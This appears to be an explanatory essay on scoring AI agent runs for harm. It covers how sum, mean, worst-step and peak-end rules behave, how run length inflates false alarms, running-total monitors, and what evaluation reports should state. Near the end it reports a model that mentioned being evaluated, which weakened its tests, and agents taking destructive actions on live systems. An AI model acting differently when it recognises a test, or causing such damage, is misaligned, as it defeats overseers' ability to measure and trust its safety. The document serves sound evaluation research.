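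Two studies of related tasks give some reason to suspect that model judges put too much weight on endings, though neither study had models judge a finished run. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested models with the record containing the answer at eight positions in a very long tool output. Models tended to do better when the record came late, and the effect of position ranged from 5% for GPT-4o to 75% for Mistral-large. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models that chose repeatedly between two options mostly followed the latest outcome, while people drew on more of their earlier experience.

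A simple, direct test would be to take a run with a known harm, add a mildly harmful step that repairs nothing, and see whether the judge's score improves. In the run 2-5-8, which ends with the leak of customer records, an extra step with a rating of 4 might be overwriting a colleague's unrelated draft. Because the overwriting has nothing to do with the leak, it does the same harm wherever it occurs, so the researcher can also put it at the start. The next table shows what each rule predicts.

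| Version of the run | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmful step at the end: 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 8 | 6 |
| Harmful step at the start: 4-2-5-8 | 19 | 4.75 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless step at the end: 2-5-8-0 | 15 | 3.75 | 8 | 4 |

If the harmful step improves the score only when it comes at the end, the judge gives the ending too much weight. If it improves the score equally in both places, the judge behaves as if it averaged the steps. The harmless step shows whether extra length alone changes the score. Adding a real repair, such as getting the recipient to delete the email unread, would also help, because a judge whose score doesn't improve after the repair may simply be ignoring the last step.

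The judge should see the full transcript of each version in a new session, without any earlier scores. A scale from 0 to 10 is better than pass or fail, since both versions of a transcript with a serious leak would probably fail. One pair of scores is weak evidence, because scores vary. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about (2.8 × 1 / 0.2)² = 196 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2 points at the 5% significance level.

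Researchers could also give the judge only a list of ratings, as Varey and Kahneman did. If the judge's score improves with the list as well as with the transcript, the error lies at least partly in how it combines harms. They should use new numbers, because 2-5-8-4 appears in several published papers and a model may have learned the right answer from them.

Finally, the judge should compare the two versions side by side, in both orders. People seem to avoid the error when they see both versions together, but models might not. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that model judges comparing two runs may prefer the longer one whether or not its extra steps add anything. A judge with that bias would choose the more harmful version even when it sees both.

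## How the rules behave as runs get longer

The length of a run can distort both a score from a formula and a judge's overall impression. If two agents do the same work and the same damage, one in 50 steps and the other in 500, they should ideally get the same score. But every common way of combining step ratings can give them different scores.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

An agent can compress a customer file and send it to an outside address with one command or with two. The leak is the same either way, but the score depends on how the rater treats the two commands.

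| Record of the leak | Ratings | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two commands, each rated for the whole leak | 8-8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Two commands, with the harm split equally | 4-4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two commands, with the harm counted at the second | 0-8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Counting the harm once, at a single step, protects the sum and the maximum, as it does with the posted phone number. But the mean still depends on how the agent divides its harmless work. If the agent reads ten documents in one call and then leaks the file, the mean is 4. If it reads them in ten calls, the mean is 0.73.

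Unlike a plain sum of step ratings, Kahneman's integral avoids this problem because it multiplies each rating by the length of time it covers. An hour of steady pain has the same total whether someone reports it every minute or every five minutes.

An agent's work also has no natural boundaries between steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that how a model's output is divided into steps depends on the system that scores it. Some systems use a rule of thumb, such as starting a new step wherever the model was unsure what to write next.

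Moving the boundaries between steps can change the ratings too. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) merged some steps in maths solutions, split others and inserted noise. Models that score each step became worse at finding the first error. F1 scores fell by an average of 5.2% for the researchers' own models and 7.5% for standard ones.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

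To imitate the integral, an evaluator needs a unit of exposure, meaning a quantity by which to multiply each rating.

| Unit | Harms it suits | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuing harms, such as an outage | The harm is instant but lasting |
| Tool calls | Harms that could occur at any call | The agent combines several actions in one call |
| Irreversible actions | Deletions, payments and sent messages | One command affects many files |

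Time is a good unit for measuring the risk when an agent leaves a file open to the public for six minutes. If the rater gives a 4 to every step during that period, an agent that takes 20 steps gets a total of 80 and an agent that takes 5 gets 20, although the file was exposed for equally long. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for robots, measures the time a robot spends in risky states, such as being too close to a hot object. It reports this separately from the total safety cost, which can be the same for a brief spike in danger and a long period of it. But time is a poor unit for a deletion, which takes a fraction of a second and may do permanent damage.

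Tool calls and conversation turns are easy to count, and the counts show how many opportunities for harm a run contained. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), for example, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% with one turn to 22% over the full conversation, so both rates are hard to interpret without the number of turns.

If evaluators count irreversible actions, an agent can't lower its rate of harm by reading more documents. But someone has to decide which actions are irreversible, and a command that deletes a hundred files still counts once. The evaluator can count deleted files instead, but that works only for deletions. A run with both deletions and leaks needs two counts, or a way to convert both into amounts of harm.

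### Dividing an experience changes its rating

The way a record is divided can also influence a judge who uses no formula. Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, played annoying sounds to 54 students, who rated each one from 0 to 100. The sounds had the same overall intensity, but their loudness changed in different patterns. Some were continuous, while others had five-second silences between their parts.

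| Pattern | Continuous | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Gets louder towards the end | 81.5 | 74.3 |
| Gets quieter towards the end | 51.3 | 58.8 |

Dividing the sounds roughly halved the effect of the pattern. In a second experiment, 120 students watched the value of an investment portfolio change either smoothly or in five distinct steps, and the steps again weakened the effect of the pattern. All the versions lasted equally long, so the extra silence can't fully explain the first result.

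Ariely and Zauberman suggest that once a part is over, people remember how good or bad it was but not how it changed over time, and then they roughly average the parts. They illustrate this with a rule that averages the mean rating and the final rating. The next table shows the results of this rule for the series 4-5-6-7-8-9 and its reverse.

| How the series is divided | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|
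| One piece | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| Three pairs, scored separately and averaged | 6.75 | 6.25 |
| Six single ratings, averaged | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Software that splits a long transcript into chunks, has a model score each one and averages the scores would affect an agent run in much the same way, making the ending matter less but also moving the verdict towards a mean. Asking people for moment-by-moment ratings had a similar effect in both experiments, so a reviewer who has just rated every step may give a different overall verdict from one who has only read the run.

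### Small rating errors add up

More steps also give the rater more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every step in a run is harmless and should get a 0, but the rater wrongly gives 1% of steps a 5. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same formula as for real hazards that compound over a run. The next table shows how many harmless runs would fail under three fixed limits.

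| Steps in the run | Fails if any step is rated 5 or more | Fails if the sum is 10 or more | Fails if the mean is 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | Almost none |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | Almost none |

The sum of the ratings averages 0.5 for harmless runs of 10 steps, 5 for 100 steps and 25 for 500 steps. A harmless run of 500 steps therefore gets about the same sum as a run with five real harms rated 5 each. The rating errors can't cancel out, because no harmless step can be rated below 0. The mean rating stays at about 0.05 at any length, and varies less from run to run as runs get longer.

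In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested a rule close to the worst-step rule on reasoning errors. Eight language models checked 237 solutions to hard physics questions. In one version, a model saw each solution one step at a time, and a single flagged step flagged the whole solution. Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 3% of the error-free solutions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged about 82%. If errors were independent, wrongly flagging 16% of steps would be enough to produce the 82% figure for ten-step solutions.

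On average, the models did slightly worse when they judged a solution step by step than when they read the whole solution (a balanced accuracy of 0.614 against 0.637, where 0.5 is chance). But Yeadon and colleagues warn that the step-by-step version also hid the later steps, so accumulated false flags may not explain the whole difference.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for agent runs. Hong and colleagues found that most of their system's false alarms came from excessive caution about security-related words such as "webshell", a program for controlling a web server remotely. A rater with this weakness might flag step after step of a legitimate security task and nothing in other tasks. If 1% of harmless runs get a false 5 at every step and the rest get none, only that 1% fail under the worst-step rule, however long the runs are. But the ratings in each of those runs add up to 2,500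 after 500 steps.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were for safe runs, but these figures don't show how many of those false alarms were due to run length.

### Adjusting the limit for length

One way to control false alarms in longer runs is to raise the rater's threshold for flagging a step. To wrongly fail no more than 5% of harmless runs, the worst-step rule needs a false-flag rate of about 0.05% per step for 100-step runs and 0.01% for 500-step runs. A rater that flags so rarely will probably miss more real harms.

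Another option is to require more flags in longer runs. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, failing a run only after 2 flags in 10 steps, 4 in 100 or 10 in 500 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. However, a run with a single real leak would pass, which the worst-step rule is meant to prevent.

An evaluator can avoid assuming that errors are independent by setting the limit from the scores of whole runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collect runs known to have succeeded and choose a limit that only 10% of them exceed. The limit then reflects how errors cluster. It may be wrong for runs longer than those used to set it, so the evaluator needs separate limits for short and long runs.

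Most alarms can be false even when the limit is correct. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combined detector in that study caught 63% of failures. If only 5% of runs failed, three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

The obvious way to correct a sum for run length is to subtract a fixed amount for each step. *SCI-PRM* (2026), which scores solutions to science problems by adding up step scores, does this so that a solution doesn't score higher just by being long. In the example with false 5s, subtracting 0.05 per step would bring the average sum for harmless runs back to zero. But if the rater made no mistakes, the same subtraction would cancel out the rating of a real leak rated 8 after 160 harmless steps.

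Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, use a running total that avoids part of this problem. Their monitor gives each step a suspicion score Sₜ based on signals such as unexpected screens and phrases like "not working", with higher scores for steps that look less like those in successful runs. The total is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5),

and an alarm goes off if W reaches a set limit. Suppose the scores are 2-0-0-0-2. W goes from 1.5 to 1, 0.5 and 0, then back to 1.5, so the two isolated scores never build up. With scores of 2-2-2, it climbs to 4.5. Because W can't fall below zero, a long quiet stretch doesn't earn the agent credit to spend on later trouble.

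W can still decline after a harmful step, so an evaluator who wants to score finished runs this way should use the highest value W reached, which further steps can't lower.

Kumar and colleagues tested the alarm on 361 desktop tasks, 71 of which the agent failed. They set the limit so that no more than 10% of successful runs should set off the alarm, and 6.6% did. The alarm caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so an alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of the failures. The false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model did the planning, so the limit did not transfer to a different agent.

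They also tried a limit designed to hold however long a run continues. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes fair bets that the run is not an ordinary successful one. If the run is ordinary, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 units, so an alarm at that point has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. In the tests, the rate was 9.7%. This version gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures.

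Running totals are better at detecting persistent trouble than a single serious act. With the limit Kumar and colleagues used, one step would need a score of about 17.5 to set off the alarm on its own. The alarm caught none of the failures in document-editing tasks, and the failed runs it missed typically ended quickly and showed few signs of trouble. All of these were failures to complete a task, not harms.

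### One serious act among many harmless steps

The mean produced almost no false alarms in long runs, but it hides real harm. One leak rated 8 among harmless steps gives a mean of 8/n in a run of n steps. In a run of 49 tool calls, the average in the *AgentDoG2* test set, that is 0.16. Under the earlier limit of 0.5, the leak would not be flagged in any run longer than 16 steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* similarly warns that agents on long tasks can look safe on average while occasionally producing a catastrophic chain of actions.

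Lowering the limit helps only up to a point, because false flags make the mean vary from run to run. The next table compares the effect of the leak with the standard deviation (the typical size of that variation), again assuming independent false 5s on 1% of steps.

| Steps in the run | Added to the mean by the leak | Standard deviation due to false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
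| 500 | 0.016 | 0.022 |

By 500 steps, the leak makes less difference to the average than the ordinary variation between harmless runs. A sum has the same problem if all the runs are equally long, because multiplying both columns by the number of steps doesn't change which is larger. The maximum can separate the leak from the errors, since 8 is higher than 5, but only if the rater never gives a harmless step an 8.

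### Comparing rules on the same runs

One repair to the worst-step rule is to take the mean of the three highest ratings. Once a run has three steps, further harmless ones don't lower this mean, and a single false flag affects it less than it affects the maximum. Naagarajan and Streif compared this rule with three others on 13 datasets. They scored each step by how far the agent's internal activity departed from its usual pattern in successful runs, then checked how well each rule separated failed runs from successful ones. In the next table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

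| Task and agent | Runs | Maximum | Mean | Three highest | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and shop customer service, Llama 8B | 165 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| Same, with a different simulated customer | 150 | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| Airline customer service, Llama 70B | 50 | 0.834 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.816 |
| School maths, Qwen 7B | 1,319 | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
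| School maths, Qwen 32B | 300 | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |

The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of the 13 datasets, and the mean of the three highest ratings was significantly better than the maximum on three. Naagarajan and Streif think averaging helps in maths because a wrong answer disturbs several steps slightly, while a customer-service run often fails at the single step where the agent gives up. The evidence that the maximum works best for agent runs is thin. It did best on two of the customer-service sets, but on shop tasks alone all four rules scored below chance.

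Zhang and colleagues compared four rules for picking the best of up to 128 solutions to a maths problem. Higher step scores were better, so their worst-step rule used the minimum score. The percentages are averages across several models and two sets of problems.

| Rule | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum (the worst step) | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum (the best step) | 45.88% |

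The mean and worst-step rules differ by only 0.11 points. Zhang and colleagues still chose the worst step as their standard rule, reasoning that one error invalidates a proof. The solutions they print have five steps each, so the small difference is weak evidence of how the rules would compare on runs of 500 steps.

Rules with similar accuracy can also respond differently to length. If every step scores 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten steps and 0.39 for nine, so leaving out a step raises the score. The geometric mean is 0.9 either way. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) deleted a necessary step from one maths solution, put the shortened version among 32 candidates and checked whether the rule's choice changed. The choice changed more often under the product in all 14 combinations of scoring model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically clear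 in 11.

But when Zheng used one of the scoring models on unedited solutions, the product and the geometric mean were almost equally accurate. Each chose 447 correct answers out of 500 on easier problems, and on harder ones the product chose 372 and the geometric mean 369. The best rule may also depend on what scores the steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies that found this, and in its own tests the last-step rule beat the product by only 0.1 points with one model and 1 point with another.

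These studies measured reasoning errors in maths and task failure in customer service, not harm. The customer-service runs usually failed because the agent stopped too early. In one large sample, only 11.1% of the failed runs contained an action that made the goal impossible to reach. None of the studies compared a plain sum of harm ratings with the other rules. The nearest equivalent is the product of the scores, which ranks solutions in the same order as the sum of their logarithms.

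A plain sum might have done well because of run length rather than risk. Failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, so their sums would tend to be higher even if every step had the same rating. Failed shop runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so run length would make the sum worse at identifying failures there.

### What the run labels already assume

These comparisons had an independent standard of success, because a maths answer is right or wrong and a program can check whether the customer's booking changed correctly. Harm is harder to check this way, because the final database can look correct even if the agent also read a stranger's card number aloud.

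Evaluators therefore often have a person or model read each run and label it safe or unsafe. If they then choose the aggregation rule that best matches those labels, they get the rule that best imitates the labeller's judgement of the whole run. That can be useful if such judgements are expensive, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

If the labellers give too much weight to endings and rate 2-5-8-4 as less harmful than 2-5-8, the peak-end average would match their labels, and the sum would be marked wrong for ranking the longer run as worse. The labels might also change if someone divided the transcripts differently, as the ratings of sounds did in Ariely and Zauberman's work.

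*AgentDoG2* labels a run unsafe if at least one step is unsafe, so the maximum step rating would match every run label if each step were rated correctly. A test on data labelled this way can show how well a rater finds unsafe steps, but it can't show that the worst step should determine the judgement of the whole run.

Evaluators could instead measure the damage directly, for example in hours of repair work. This would make the standard independent of anyone's impression of the run, and it could expose a rule that ignores repeated harm. But repair hours add up, so this standard favours summing the ratings. Someone who thinks one serious breach is worse than any number of small repairs would reject the standard, so comparing rules against it could not change their mind.

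## How an evaluation report should present the result

No test can show which rule is right for every reader, so an evaluator should publish enough information for readers to apply their own. If a report gives only a harm score of 1.2, for example, readers can't tell whether that is good or bad. The next table lists what they need, filled in for an invented test of two office agents.

| What to state | Entry for the invented test | Why it matters |
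|---|---|---|
| What the rating measures | Hours of work needed to repair the harm | Hours can be added, but grades such as "medium" and "high" can't |
| Who rated the steps, and what they saw | A trained reviewer with the full record of the run | Someone who saw each step alone would miss harm that comes from a combination |
| What counts as a step | One tool call and its result | Splitting one command into two can change the score |
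| Rule | Total hours for each run, averaged over the runs | A different rule may reverse the ranking |
| Threshold | A step that costs 8 hours or more is severe | A lower threshold would count more runs as severe |
| Number and length of runs | 300 runs on 300 different tasks, 50 steps each | Longer runs give the agent more chances to do harm and the rater more chances to make mistakes |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adds the versions of the model, prompts and tools to this list, because the same model can be riskier with different tools or permissions. If a language model did the rating, readers also need its name, its prompt and how often its ratings matched human ratings. The survey recommends checking strict rules, such as never running unapproved code, with a fixed program rather than a model judge. It also advises reporting results from ordinary tasks separately from results under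 attack, much as Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average.

### Steps, runs and the worst runs

The survey recommends publishing results for both steps and runs. A histogram of violations by step shows where in a run they happen and which tools are involved. The run-level figure is the share of runs with at least one violation.

Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in 100 runs of 50 steps, so 2% of its steps are violations. If every run contains one violation, 100% of the runs are affected, and the agent probably has a bad habit. If two runs contain 50 each, only 2% of the runs are affected, and the developer should find out what went wrong in those two.

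Neither figure shows how bad the worst runs were. One measure of this is the catastrophic event rate, the share of runs that did unacceptable harm. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%.

For example, if the five worst of 100 runs have scores of 40, 20, 12, 10 and 8, the CVaR for the worst 5% is 90/5 = 18. A simpler measure, value at risk, is the score at which the worst 5% begins, here 8. If the worst run's score rose from 40 to 400, the value at risk would still be 8, but the CVaR would rise to 90. The general formula also covers shares that don't come to a whole number of runs:

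CVaR = the smallest possible value of c + E[max(0, X − c)] / q,

where X is the score of a run, q is the chosen share and c can be any number. In the example, c = 8 gives 8 + 0.5/0.05 = 18.

CVaR is an average over the worst runs, so it suits amounts of harm but not severity grades. For grades, the evaluator should report the number of runs at each grade. The average can also include very few runs. The worst 1% of 100 runs is a single run, and another 100 runs might give a completely different figure, so a report should state how many runs the average includes.

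The survey also suggests reporting the number of steps before the first violation, which separates agents that fail immediately from agents that drift into unsafe behaviour. A plain average can mislead because it leaves out clean runs, those with no violation. If one agent first commits a violation at step 40 in half of its runs, and another does so at step 10 in one run out of 100, the averages are 40 and 10. The second agent looks worse although it is far safer. A plot of the share of runs still clean after each step is better, with an adjustment for runs that finish early.

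### How long the danger lasted

The robot safety tests in *ForesightSafety-VLA* report exposure time to separate a brief danger from a prolonged one. For each kind of danger, the software tracks the robot's safety margin, such as its distance from a hot object minus the minimum safe distance. A warning zone begins before the margin reaches zero, and exposure time is the number of steps the robot spends in that zone or beyond it.

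In one test, a robot successfully lifted a pot but spent most of the run at risk:

| Danger | Share of the run at risk | Crossed the hard limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much force | 5% | No |
| Heat | 40% | No |
| Too close to an obstacle or edge | 60% | Yes |
| Any of these | 62% | Yes |

A list of violations would show only that the robot briefly crossed one limit. The first three rows add up to 105%, but the robot was at risk for only 62% of the run because the dangers overlapped. To measure overall exposure, an evaluator should count each step once. For an office agent, exposure time could be how long a private folder was public or how long a contractor kept access after finishing the work.

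The robot tests also record whether each success or failure was safe. OpenVLA-oft, the best of four robot control models, completed its task in 48% of runs, and one in eight of those successes was unsafe. ACT, the weakest, succeeded in 32% of runs, and three in eight of those successes were unsafe. More than half of ACT's failures were also unsafe, so its lower success rate did not result from safer behavior.

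### What a percentage is a percentage of

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified the steps that agents took on reasoning tasks, for instance as planning, using a tool or checking earlier work. One agent combined the model Kimi-K2.6 with ZeroClaw, software that connects a model to its tools. In the runs where this agent answered questions from a hard exam set incorrectly, checking made up 3.4% or 26.7% of the steps, depending on how the share was calculated.

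The lower figure is the average of each run's share, so every run counts equally. The higher one is the share across all runs' steps pooled together, so long runs count for more. One run supplied 211 of the 217 checking steps. In another group of 75 runs, tool use made up 61.0% of the pooled steps but 1.3% when runs were weighted equally, again because of a single run.

These figures concern reasoning, not safety, but the same thing can happen with harmful steps. If one run contained 211 of an agent's 217 harmful steps, the pooled figure would reflect the operator's repair work, while the equally weighted figure would be closer to a typical run. A report should give both figures and the largest run's contribution to the pooled one.

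Pooling can also hide a difference between agents. Zhou and colleagues measured how often runs with wrong answers contained pointless repetition. The rate was 36.8% with OpenCode, another program of the same kind, and 39.4% with ZeroClaw. But OpenCode's rate was 8 to 14 percentage points lower with each of the three models they tested. The overall gap was small because 40% of the OpenCode runs used Qwen, the model most prone to repetition, compared with 22% of the ZeroClaw runs. Reporting results separately for each model prevents this mistake.

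An evaluator should also say what happened to runs that crashed or received no rating. Zhou and colleagues keep such runs in their reports and don't count a retry as an additional run. In a safety test, leaving out crashed runs could hide harm that the agent did before the crash.

### What a clean record supports

If an agent does no harm in 300 runs, its true rate of harmful runs may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that 300 independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 1%. For n clean runs, the limit is approximately 3/n.

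The limit is the highest rate the test couldn't rule out, not an estimate of the rate itself. An operator who plans 1,000 runs must still allow for about ten harmful ones. The survey mentions that many teams accept a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% in high-risk tests. Showing a rate that low at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the judge notices every harm. If the 300 runs are really 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, there are only 30 independent results and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. If the runs are independent but the judge misses 40% of harmful ones, the limit is about 1.7%.

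More runs don't help if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated much more often than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made the test results less informative.

An agent in use may also try the same thing many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the risk then depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. The paper reanalyses a 2024 test that split a task into four milestones and started the agent ten times at each one. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all 40 attempts.

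If the success rate is the same at every milestone, this record can't rule out, at 97.5% confidence, a rate of up to 8.8% per attempt at a milestone. When a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and such a streak can start at only seven of the ten attempts. When the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and there are 210 ways to choose four attempts out of ten. The next table shows the highest chance of finishing the task that the record can't rule out.

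| Attempts | A failure erases all progress | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 98% |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts an operator could allow while keeping the chance of completion at or below 1%. The limit is 169 if failures erase the agent's progress (185 with a more exact computer calculation), but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The evaluator therefore needs to state how many attempts the agent will get and whether it can save its work between them.

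These numbers depend on the assumption that, whatever has happened earlier in the run, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test. The test doesn't check this, and the assumption can fail if the same thing helps the agent pass several milestones, such as a stolen password that opens every system the agent needs.

### Searching for unlikely runs

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare harms. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for harmful runs instead.

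A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from several likely continuations, so one request can lead to many different runs. The researchers' system, BOA, arranges the possible continuations in a tree and carries out the agent's tool calls in a test environment. It covers a range of early branches, then concentrates on those that a judge rates as most likely to become unsafe. It leaves out runs that are much less likely than a typical run of the same length, with the cut-off chosen by the evaluator. The result is

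safety score = probability of the safe runs / probability of all the runs within the cut-off.

If three runs are within the cut-off, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the last is unsafe, the score is (0.5 + 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.875. Weighting by probability is essential because a search for unsafe runs would otherwise make every agent seem dangerous.

Lin and colleagues tried BOA on 72 requests with four older open models. All four models had passed 16 of these requests in the standard test, which runs each request once and always picks the most likely text. On those 16, Llama-3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88, so the standard test had missed a substantial risk. BOA's search took two to six minutes per request.

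BOA was compared only with a single standard run, so the results don't show whether a search finds more than several hundred random runs would with the same amount of compute. BOA also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible continuations, which an outside evaluator of a closed model may not have. When a search is possible, the evaluation report should give its score alongside the results of ordinary runs and state the cut-off, since a different cut-off can change the score.

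### What developers report now

Recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly count failures above some level of severity. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

The measured improvement depends on the severity threshold. The critical post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the reduction was in flags at severity 3, for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Flags at severities 1 and 2 were almost exactly as common as before. A count of all flags could show little improvement if the milder ones are much more common. Half as many flags could also mean half as many affected tasks, or the same number of tasks with fewer flags in each,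 so a report should give the number of flags and the number of affected tasks.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions on live systems. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed 8.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 25.0%. These rates cover one kind of harm in a purpose-built test, so readers can't compare them with OpenAI's count of flags on everyday coding tasks.

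A lower failure rate doesn't always mean lower overall risk. *Section 4a*, another part of the same summary, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. This is because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If failures become ten times rarer but each does twenty times the damage, the expected harm doubles.

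Anthropic also gives each model an overall risk level in words. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, notes that the level for alignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". In that card, Anthropic mentions being less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which is probably why the level rose. A verdict like this can reflect evidence that isn't in any failure rate, but readers can't recalculate it.

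### A model results table

In the invented test of two office agents, agent A misfiled three documents in each of 60 runs, all within the first 25 steps. Each took two hours to fix. Agent B made a folder of customer data public at step 41 in each of six runs and left it public until the run ended. Each exposure took ten hours to deal with. Neither agent did any other harm.

The evaluator should choose the main measure and the threshold before seeing the results, because either agent can look safer depending on which row of the table is used. The upper limits in the table are at 95% confidence.

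| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Worse | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any harm | 20% | 2% | A | Something goes wrong ten times as often with agent A. |
| Mean total harm per run | 1.2 hours | 0.2 hours | A | Agent A causes six times as much repair work. |
| Worst step in each run, averaged over all runs | 0.4 hours | 0.2 hours | A | The many clean runs hide how serious agent B's worst steps are. |
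| Runs with a severe step | 0% (upper limit 1.0%) | 2.0% (upper limit 3.9%) | B | Only agent B did severe harm, but the test can't rule out a rate of up to 1% for agent A. |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | 6 hours | 10 hours | B | Agent B does more damage in its three worst runs. |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 6 hours | 4 hours | A | The ranking reverses because nine of agent B's 15 worst runs were clean. |
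| Steps with customer data public | 0% | 0.4% | B | Agent B left the data public for ten steps in each of six runs. |
| Runs still clean after 25 steps | 80% | 100% | A | A test that stopped at 25 steps would have given agent B a perfect record. |
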